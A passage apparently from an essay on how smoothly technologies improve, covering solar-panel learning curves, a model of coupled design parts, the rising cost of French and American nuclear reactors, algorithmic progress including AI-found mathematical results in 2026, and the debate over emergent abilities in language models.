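No single change accounted for as much as a quarter of the total fall in cost. Efficiency contributed most before 2001, and factory size contributed most afterwards, as the typical factory grew from about 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000. In the formula, each doubling of a factory's output cuts the costs that depend on its size by about 17% per panel, so this growth alone cut them by more than 60%. When savings from one source slowed, savings from another grew, and the total cost kept falling. However, the estimates cover only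 three dates, so they cannot show whether each change came smoothly or in steps.

"Learning curve" is a slightly misleading name. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 48% of the fall in cost to gains in efficiency, wafer size and silicon use, which they credit to research and development. They credit factory practice mainly with reducing the number of scrapped panels, which accounts for 7%. Growing production still mattered, because a larger market paid for private research and bigger factories.

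Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this accounting overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This objection is compatible with the figures, because a cost formula can show that larger factories saved money but not how likely anyone was to build them.

### A model of coupled parts

McNerney and colleagues wanted to explain why costs so often follow Wright's law, and why the rate differs between technologies. They imagine a design with n parts, each with its own cost, and add these up to get the total. The parts are coupled, and in the simplest version each one affects the cost of d parts, counting itself, and so has ties to d − 1 others. Improvement then comes from repeating four steps:

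1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the cluster of d parts that it affects.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the new versions if the cluster's total cost falls, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose a part can cost anything from nothing to $1, with every value equally likely, and that each part now costs 10 cents. If the parts are independent (d = 1), a redesign succeeds whenever the new cost is below 10 cents, which happens one time in ten. If redesigning one part also changes the costs of two others (d = 3), the three now cost 30 cents together, and their new random costs must add up to less than that. The chance is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 222. Most redesigns that make one part much cheaper fail because they make the other two more expensive.

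Coupling matters even more as the design gets better. Once every part costs 5 cents, a redesign of an independent part succeeds one time in 20, half as often as before. A redesign of a three-part cluster succeeds about one time in 1,800, an eighth as often. In general, halving the cost makes the next success 2^d times rarer. The successes themselves stay the same size in percentage terms, with an average saving of a half for an independent part and a quarter for a cluster of three. Each further halving of the cost therefore takes about 2^d times as many attempts as the one before, which gives a power law:

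cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

The symbol γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. It equals 1 in the example and is higher where cheap versions are rarer. If the number of attempts grows in step with production, cost follows Wright's law with b = 1/(γd). Each doubling of attempts halves the cost when γd is 1 and cuts it by about 21% when γd is 3, which is close to the 20% that researchers often find in practice. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts in the first case and a thousand times as many in the second.

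A design with more parts takes longer to start improving, but the number of parts does not appear in the exponent. The eventual rate of improvement depends only on the coupling and on γ, so a machine with thousands of loosely connected parts can end up improving faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

### Bottlenecks, stalls and sudden gains

In real designs, some parts have many more connections than others. A part can get cheaper when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, and its easiest route to improvement is the redesign that involves the smallest cluster. McNerney and colleagues show that the whole technology eventually improves only as fast as its bottleneck, the part whose easiest route involves the largest cluster. The size of that cluster replaces d in the formula.

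The simulations covered three designs of seven parts, with 50,000 runs of each. In one design, four parts tied for slowest to improve, and each could be improved only by changing a cluster of two parts together. Good and bad luck among the four partly cancelled out, so the total cost fell steadily. In another, the slowest part needed a cluster of four, while the next slowest needed only two. The total cost of that design stayed flat for long stretches and occasionally dropped steeply, and two runs could look very different.

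A small example shows where the drops come from. Suppose a machine costs $100, with $60 going to one part that is hard to make cheaper and $40 to all the others. Engineers halve the cost of the other parts three times, to $20, $10 and $5. The machine's cost falls to $80, then $70, then $65, so the savings shrink from 20% to 12.5% to 7%, and the technology appears to be reaching its limit. Then someone halves the cost of the $60 part. The machine now costs $35, a fall of 46% in one step, although this advance halved the cost of what it improved, just as the earlier ones did.

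A long stall is therefore weak evidence that a technology can't improve much further. Someone tracking only the total cost would have expected ever smaller savings. Breaking that cost down would have shown the bottleneck's share growing from 60% to 92%, which meant a large drop was possible, but not when it would come.

### Comparing the model with data

McNerney and colleagues plotted the cost histories of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors and fitted a power law to each. The graphs show that power laws describe some real technologies fairly well, but not that coupling sets the rate. The match with the common 20% learning rate doesn't show this either, because γ is hard to measure on its own, and a suitable γ would make almost any amount of coupling fit. Their more exact tests compared the formula with their own simulations.

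To test the model properly, they proposed calculating the coupling in many technologies and checking whether the more tightly coupled ones had improved more slowly. The coupling can be calculated from a design structure matrix, a table that engineers sometimes draw up to record which parts of a product affect which others. When the paper came out in 2011, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the team had started to compare the model with data on many technologies. She thought the model was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different designs, such as two kinds of solar cell.

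Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, attempted a version of the test. They found only one technology with both a published matrix and a known rate of improvement, so they turned to patents. Reading 60 of them closely, they noticed that words such as "prevent" and "undesirable" often appeared where changing one part had caused trouble in another. They then counted six words of this kind in patents from 27 fields whose performance had been improving by 3% to 65% a year. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The inverse of the word count had a correlation of 0.56 with the rate of improvement, so it accounts for about 31% of the variation in that rate.

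This is moderate support from a crude measure. Inventors may write "prevent" for reasons unrelated to coupling, which could hide a stronger relationship. Patent lawyers in different fields may also word patents differently, which could create a false relationship. Basnet and Magee tested only the average speed of improvement, so the explanation of stalls and sudden drops still rests on the simulations.

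Coupling should differ between technologies for a physical reason. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can isolate the parts from one another electrically. The parts of a high-power machine have to match or energy is wasted, and side effects such as heat grow with the power. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one part several functions. By this reasoning, a nuclear power station should be among the harder things to improve one part at a time.

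### Why reactors became more expensive

France gave nuclear power unusually good conditions. From the early 1970s it built 58 pressurised-water reactors, which eventually supplied almost 80% of its electricity. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered them in series and began with a proven design under licence from the American company Westinghouse. Regulation was stable, and protest had little effect. Yet construction costs rose, as Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, shows for each series in turn:

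| Series | Reactors | Typical size in megawatts | Average construction time in months | Estimated cost per kilowatt in 1998 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 | 11,000 to 13,300 |

The last series of French reactors cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as the first. If the cost per kilowatt had fallen by 20% with each doubling of the number of reactors, the 58th reactor would have cost about 27% as much as the first.

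Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, mainly blames changes to the design for the rising costs. EDF moved to larger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, but more complicated building sites, longer construction and fixing new technical problems cost more than the larger size saved. Manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted a wholly French reactor. The result was the N4, a design so new that its builders could use little of what they had learned before. EDF had also ordered more capacity than the country needed, and after 1981 it stretched out construction to keep its skilled workers. Grubler thinks that better safety features had only a small effect.

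This looks like coupling, since making a reactor larger or its design more French meant changing many other things too. But the model of coupled parts can't produce a rise in cost, because it rejects every redesign that makes a cluster more expensive. EDF couldn't do that, because it learned what a new series cost only after years of construction, when it had already ordered more reactors of the same kind. Coupling may explain why savings were hard to find, but to explain the rise in cost, we also need the fact that projects took too long for a utility to reject a bad design in time.

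Grubler's explanation doesn't easily account for the first three series in the table, which had almost the same design and size, yet the estimated cost rose by a third between them. These figures may be his least reliable, because he had to infer each reactor's cost from the programme's total annual spending. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses construction costs that France's national audit office published in 2012 and finds a smaller overall rise. It also finds that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type, though larger reactors still cost more.

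#### The dispute over other countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) argues that earlier researchers drew general conclusions from the United States and France alone. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries and concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Cost trends differed so much between countries, even for similar reactors, that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus thought reactor size, utility structure and regulation mattered more than experience. *Not Dead Yet*, from the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, describes costs in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India as fairly stable.

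In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) instead read the same graphs as showing that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country. Costs appear to fall only in South Korea, whose figures come from the national utility and have not been independently audited. They add that the French audit office left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which also weakens the case for a smaller rise in France.

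They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Overnight costs therefore miss part of the added cost of slow construction. If spending is spread evenly and the interest rate is 5%, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months to build and about 31% to one that takes 126 months.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that reactor costs in seven countries went from falling fast to rising fast around 1970, and treats this as the disruption of a promising trend. Koomey and colleagues reply that the early American demonstration reactors produced tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most, so their falling cost reveals little about 1,000-megawatt reactors. Both sides accept that no single learning rate applies to all reactors. The differences between countries suggest that nuclear physics alone does not determine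 the cost, but none of the seven has a record close to that of solar panels.

#### Where the money went in the United States

American costs rose especially steeply. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied the 107 American plants of 1967 to 1978. They found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled (reviewed by Van Doren in *Nuclear Power*). They attribute 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services, and the rest to the equipment, materials and labour that went directly into the plant.

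Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked closely at the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explain only part of the increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. The researchers conclude that nuclear construction is vulnerable to conditions that vary by place and time, and they suggest automating more of the construction and using designs that need less material.

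Lovering and colleagues found that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is often blamed for the rise in American costs, did raise construction costs. Koomey and colleagues agree, but point out that 40% of American nuclear project cancellations came before the accident.

MIT News reports that in the American data, later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first one. This conflicts with the French evidence that repeating a design saved money. The difference may be due to who built the later plants. Grubler cites an earlier statistical study of American reactors, in which learning was weaker where the utility and the construction company were further apart. EDF employed thousands of engineers and managed construction itself, so the people who had made mistakes on one reactor could correct them on the next. A new company building the same design at a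 new site has less of that experience.

### Small units and repetition

Koomey and colleagues distinguish two ways to cut costs by scaling up. A company can make each unit larger, as EDF did, or make many more units, as solar manufacturers did. They judge that the second has worked far better for energy technologies.

Two broader studies from 2020 reached similar conclusions. In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies with very different unit sizes and found that those with small, cheap units tended to have higher learning rates and to spread faster. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt sorted technologies by how complex their designs are and how much builders must adapt them to each site or customer. Solar panels are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex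 and need extensive adaptation. Malhotra and Schmidt argue that technologies like solar panels have higher learning rates because experience gained in one place applies almost everywhere.

Solar manufacturers get far more attempts than reactor builders. A typical solar factory in 2012 made about 3.35 million modules a year, while France completed 58 reactors in roughly three decades. A manufacturer can try a new process on a small batch, measure the result and drop the idea if it fails, much as in the model of coupled parts. A reactor designer may have to wait five or ten years for the result, and the utility is left with the reactor even if the result is poor.

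A technology's cost record is also smoother when many units are built. One faulty solar panel has no visible effect on the average cost, but when only a few reactors are built, luck at one building site can look like a trend. Leaving a single very expensive reactor out of the N4 series lowers the series' average cost from 13,300 francs per kilowatt to 11,000.

It is hard to determine how much of this is due to size itself, because small products also tend to have simpler designs, be made in factories instead of at outdoor sites, and face lighter regulation. A reactor small enough for factory production would share some of these advantages, but it would still contain a chain reaction and need approval from a nuclear regulator. Small size also doesn't fully explain solar's record, since the panels stayed small while the factories making them became a thousand times larger.

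### How well learning curves forecast

A curve that fits the past may still forecast badly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas on the costs and production of 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind.

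Farmer and François Lafond then asked how large the errors should be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), they treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost falls by the usual percentage plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not cancel the shock. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is

error in log cost ≈ K × √(τ + τ²/m)

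Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past years from which the forecaster estimated the trend. The τ term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, and it is the larger of the two when τ is greater than m.

With yearly shocks of about 10% and a record of 20 years, a forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.1 one year ahead, 1.3 five years ahead and 1.9 twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, which makes the likely errors larger. When they tested the full method on 53 technologies, the errors grew roughly as predicted. However, they had left out technologies with no clear improvement, so the result applies to technologies whose costs are already falling. It would have been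 little help to a forecaster in 1970 who assumed that reactor costs were falling.

Even solar panels, which are famous for their smooth progress, would have surprised a careful forecaster. According to the ITRPV, cumulative shipments were 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2003 and had doubled ten times by the end of 2025. Kavlak and colleagues give a cost of $4.08 per watt for 2001, and earlier studies had found a learning rate of 20%. Together, these figures produce a forecast of about $0.44 per watt for 2025, nearly five times the actual price of $0.09. The comparison is rough because it sets a cost against a price, but solar panels clearly ended up far ahead of their earlier trend, through a lasting change of pace over two decades.

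### When the design itself changes

The model of coupled parts has other gaps. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that its redesigns are blind guesses, whereas real engineers learn from failures and know some science. Costs can approach zero in the model, but a real panel needs glass, aluminium and silver, and the cost of such materials stayed high in 2025, according to the ITRPV. The model also applies only to quantities that add up across the parts. A rocket, for example, works only when every part works, so improving nine parts out of ten may have no visible effect until somebody fixes the tenth.

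The most serious gap in the model is that the pattern of connections never changes. Engineers can improve the parts of a given design forever, but they can't replace it with a different kind. McNerney and colleagues suggest letting the pattern evolve, and they expect a technology to improve faster when a new design has less coupling. We still wouldn't know when the new design will arrive or how good it will be at first.

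A new design does not have to cause a jump. Solar manufacturers recently switched from PERC cells to TOPCon cells, which overtook them in 2024. The ITRPV lists the efficiency of TOPCon modules as 23.5%, about 8% higher than the 21.7% of PERC modules, and the two types now sell at almost the same price. Respondents to the roadmap's survey expect the next type, tandem cells, which add a second light-absorbing layer, to reach mass production around 2027 and raise module efficiency to about 27.4% in 2028. Each new type competes with a mature product that is already nearly as good, so buyers see a modest improvement.

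France's N4 reactor was also a new design, and it raised the cost of building generating capacity. The atomic bomb replaced chemical explosives with something thousands of times more powerful. A forecaster could not have told these three outcomes apart in advance from the old design's cost or performance record. They would have needed to examine the new design, including how well it already worked in the laboratory, how much else had to change to accommodate it, and whether its builders could try it cheaply before committing to it.

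## Algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure that solves every problem of a certain kind, such as putting any list of names in order. Algorithms are the closest historical comparison to AI models because both are software. A company that invents a better solar cell has to build or convert factories before buyers notice, whereas a programmer who learns of a better algorithm can use it the same day. Sudden gains should therefore be more likely in software. By one common measure, algorithms improve in rare, large steps, but the speed of the programs people use has risen much more evenly.

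### Rare steps in 113 families

Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by how the number of steps it takes in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, n. Bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, takes about n² steps to sort a list. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then merges them, takes about n × log₂ n steps. This makes merge sort about 100 times as fast for a list of a thousand items, and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

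*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains all the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. Just under half of the families have hardly improved since their first algorithm, even for large problems, though some of these may already be as good as mathematics allows. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In these families, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, so each additional item multiplied the work. A later one took polynomial time, so the work grew only as a fixed power of the number of items, n. In 1971 alone, algorithms for one way of arranging records for quick retrieval by computer went from exponential time to n³ and then to n log n.

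The comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The average family has about eight algorithms, but Sherry and Thompson count a new one as an improvement only if it reduces how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. By that standard, the average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. With so few improvements, progress can hardly be smooth, and Sherry and Thompson contrast it with the steady gains in computer chips. Part of the unevenness comes from their measure, though. If a programmer makes bubble sort 30% faster by using memory better, it still takes about n² steps, so the speedup doesn't count.

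The measure can also record progress that no user notices. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and later researchers reached 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reduced it to 2.25, one of dozens of computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). That equals about a thousand years of progress on the trend since 1990, but only about 13 on the trend since 1969. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program that used the 1990 method or its successors, because each has such a large fixed overhead that it would save time only on impractically large tables. They checked 65% of their algorithm families for this problem and found it rare.

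Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) examines performance in logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed between 50% and about 100% as much to the gains as better hardware did. Performance mostly rose smoothly from year to year. Go programs gained about one stone of playing strength a year for three decades, and the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.

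Some of this smoothness comes from averaging. Programs that solve logic puzzles became 5–15% faster a year on average in competitions, but the gains on particular puzzles varied widely. Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, so the reported rates of improvement are probably too high.

### Linear programming

Linear programming allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of progress, because mathematicians have worked on its theory for decades while software companies have competed on speed. A bakery might use it to work out how many loaves and cakes to bake for the most profit, given its flour and oven time. Each limit excludes the plans on one side of a straight line, so the remaining plans fill a polygon, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. With a hundred products, the polygon becomes a hundred-dimensional solid, and even 200 limits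 can give it more than 10³⁰ corners, too many to check one by one.

George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 starts at one corner of the feasible region and keeps moving along an edge to a better corner until no neighbouring corner is better. It usually finishes quickly, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner. In a March 2026 talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts still described it as much faster than theory can explain.

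Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time method in 1979. His ellipsoid method surrounds the solution with a many-dimensional oval, cuts the oval in half, draws a new oval around the half that contains the solution, and repeats. With a hundred variables, each round is guaranteed to shrink the volume by only about 0.5%. The method was a great advance in theory but slower than simplex in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the solid instead of along its edges. It also runs in polynomial time, and its successors competed seriously with simplex.

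All these guarantees had a weakness. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits, even if the numbers of products and limits stay the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a step limit that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers looked for one for decades before OpenAI released one, found by AI, on 24 November 2026. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists it alongside two related results, including a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of two-player games of chance.

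The main theoretical steps came 32, 5 and 42 years apart. Researchers made smaller advances in between. *Solving 0/1 Linear Programs in Strongly Polynomial Time with Simplex* (Kafer, 2025) dealt with the special case in which every coordinate of every corner is 0 or 1. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) gave the first strongly polynomial bound on the length of routes that may leave the edges and cut through the solid. Neither result solved the general problem.

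Commercial solvers improved on a different schedule. Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician, estimated that one production plan would have taken 82 years to compute in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a roughly 1,000-fold speedup to faster computers and a 43,000-fold speedup to better algorithms, so the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year on average. The main theoretical advances all fall outside that period. The algorithmic gains came from many engineering improvements, such as simplifying a problem before solving it, choosing better edges to follow and skipping arithmetic on zeros.

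Grace also found that some programs for mixed-integer problems, in which certain quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed each year. Robert Bixby founded the company behind one such program, CPLEX. His paper *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports that successive versions of CPLEX became more than 29,000 times as fast on these problems between 1991 and 2007, not counting hardware gains. One release in the late 1990s was about ten times as fast as the version before it, because its developers had worked through a backlog of published theory. That release's speedup was a little over a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, so practical progress wasn't perfectly even either.

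The pace also slowed. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Thorsten Koch and colleagues, 2022) found that better algorithms had made linear programming about nine times as fast over two decades, or roughly 12% faster each year, and mixed-integer programming about fifty times as fast, or roughly 22% faster each year. According to Koch and colleagues, these figures understate the gain because the old programs could not solve many of the newer problems at all. Even so, a forecaster who extended the yearly doubling of the 1990s would have greatly overestimated progress on typical problems.

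It isn't clear that the new algorithm will make any solver faster. Commercial programs mostly store numbers with about 16 digits, so few of their users need a guarantee that holds for any number of digits. OpenAI's other result of that day, the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, shows the same gap between theory and practice. The conjecture was that a reasonably short path of edges connects any two corners of a solid. Since it is false, no version of simplex that strictly follows edges can always be fast. But Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and that real programs don't strictly follow edges. They shift the limits slightly as they go, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a version of simplex that does this runs in polynomial time.

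The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a similar view of OpenAI's results from October. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but expected people who understood the ideas to find some.

### Why many small gains look smooth

Solvers improved more evenly than theory did because many contributions combined to make them faster. If developers try 100 ideas a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of adding one unit to the logarithm of a program's speed, they gain 10 units in an average year and between 7 and 13 in most years. If they instead try 10,000 ideas with the same chance of success, each worth a hundredth of a unit, the average is still 10, but most years fall between 9.7 and 10.3 because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

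Now suppose that about once in twenty years somebody also finds an idea worth 100 units. The long-run average rises to 15 units a year, but nineteen years out of twenty bring about 10 units and the other brings about 110. Even thousands of small ideas don't smooth out the jump, because nothing is large enough to offset it.

How smoothly algorithms improve therefore depends on how unequal the gains are. The table compares three sets of a thousand gains. In the second set, the tenth-largest gain is a tenth the size of the largest, and in the third it is a hundredth.

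| Size of the gains | Share of the total from the largest | Share from the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1% | 1% |
| Proportional to 1 ÷ rank | 13% | 39% |
| Proportional to 1 ÷ rank² | 61% | 94% |

If the gains arrive in random order over twenty years, fifty a year, the first set produces a straight line, while the third produces a curve with one large jump, even though the researchers are equally busy every year.

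Luck also doesn't cancel out when the gains aren't independent. If all 10,000 ideas depend on the same missing tool, none works until somebody invents the tool, and then many work at once.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Something like this seems to have happened in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been settled. Of the top 100, 32 were settled in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were settled from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. By AI Impacts' formula, this is a jump of more than 33 years.

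Mathematically, these are many separate steps. Each problem needed its own proof, and a proof about prime numbers does little to solve a problem about networks. The AI systems also did not rely on one easy kind of answer. In October OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 21% of them as counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

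But it matters more to a forecaster that the 32 solutions are not independent events. If they were, the earlier pace of less than one a year would almost never produce 32 in six months. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results all came from one model given about 4,000 problems, and that the company says almost all of them took a single AI agent and a single prompt. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that has learned such a trick can try it on all 4,000 problems, including ones that a person who knows the trick may never look at.

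The cause was also more than one company's good luck. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a 1970s conjecture about which algebraic formulas are hard to compute, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs establish different bounds, so one is not just a copy of the other. OpenAI may have hurried its release in response, but both companies evidently had models that could produce such a proof.

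The evidence therefore suggests that these many separate results had one main cause, a rise in the general ability of AI models. The ability itself need not have jumped, because steady improvement can carry a model past many problems quickly if they are of similar difficulty, as happens with benchmark scores. Publication dates also make the progress look more sudden than it was, since OpenAI released hundreds of results on one day in October. Still, someone who had forecast each of the hundred problems independently would have expected about one solution a year and been wrong about dozens of them at once. Forecasts for a list of dangerous tasks could fail in the same way if all the tasks depend on one underlying ability.

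### Efficiency in training AI models

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance. For example, developers needed 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 to train a model to match AlexNet at recognising images, so training efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) uses a statistical model fitted to the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. By the paper's estimate, the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, contributed the equivalent of nearly two years of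 this progress, which makes it an important step among many.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the trend, starting from an estimated total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute training then took. Together these innovations explained a gain of less than tenfold. Others from the literature contributed a further gain of less than tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

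Larger experiments suggested where the rest came from. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, while most other innovations helped by about the same factor at every size. Extrapolating to the scale of the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it due to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The gains in training efficiency look much more like the third set in the table above than the first.

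If a new design's advantage grows with scale, one invention can produce years of smooth progress. Suppose the design needs half as much compute as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At ten thousand times the compute, it needs 1/32 as much as the old one. Since the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, the advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything else. Robin Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that better hardware speeds up algorithmic progress by letting researchers explore more ideas. More hardware also made the transformer more valuable after it had been invented.

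This explanation depends on extrapolation, because nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of today's largest models. Small experiments could give a slightly wrong growth rate, and the error would become large over many powers of ten. The total is also uncertain, since it comes from a statistical fit to models that differ in many ways. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the scale of the models, and a university that trains small ones has gained far less from better algorithms since 2012 than a company that trains the largest ones.

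Other recent estimates disagree about the speed:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of ability, arrives at somewhat higher rates than earlier work.
- Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a tentative analysis with a far higher figure.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates about threefold a year for the cost of running models, as opposed to training them.

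The estimates disagree partly because they are based on different measures. Scher's "catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Later developers can train on stronger models' output or choose data that suits the benchmarks, but these shortcuts help much less with reaching a level for the first time. The older estimates are mostly based on how well a model predicts text, while the newer ones use scores on tasks, which further training can raise sharply.

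The choice of estimate matters to any developer who schedules safety tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two- to sixfold yearly gain in efficiency estimated by Bengio and colleagues implies that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. Scher's estimate implies 300-fold. Small experiments may not settle the question in time, because developers usually try a new design on small models first, where an invention whose advantage grows with scale would look least impressive.

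## Language-model abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. As models grow and train on more text, their loss falls along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate. Skills that depend on those predictions, such as adding two numbers, often improve less smoothly, and since 2022 researchers have argued over whether some of them really appear suddenly.

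### The first reports

A group of 450 researchers compiled BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models, in 2022. As Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts, scores on most tasks rose steadily with model size, but on some they stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then jumped. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

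One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On another test, Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or the way they had trained it, and proposed an alternative, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without those changes, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

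If harmless skills could arrive without warning, dangerous ones might too, and the reports soon became part of the debate about AI safety.

### A challenge to the evidence

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers had created many of the jumps by how they scored answers. The arithmetic tasks gave credit only when every digit was right, so a model that answered 376 to 100 + 278 got zero, as did one that answered −9.34.

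The three researchers asked four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same answers by the number of digits they would have to change, add or remove to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. When they tested the models on many more questions, even the small ones beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring. A hundred questions are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. The choice of models also made the jump look sharper, because the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

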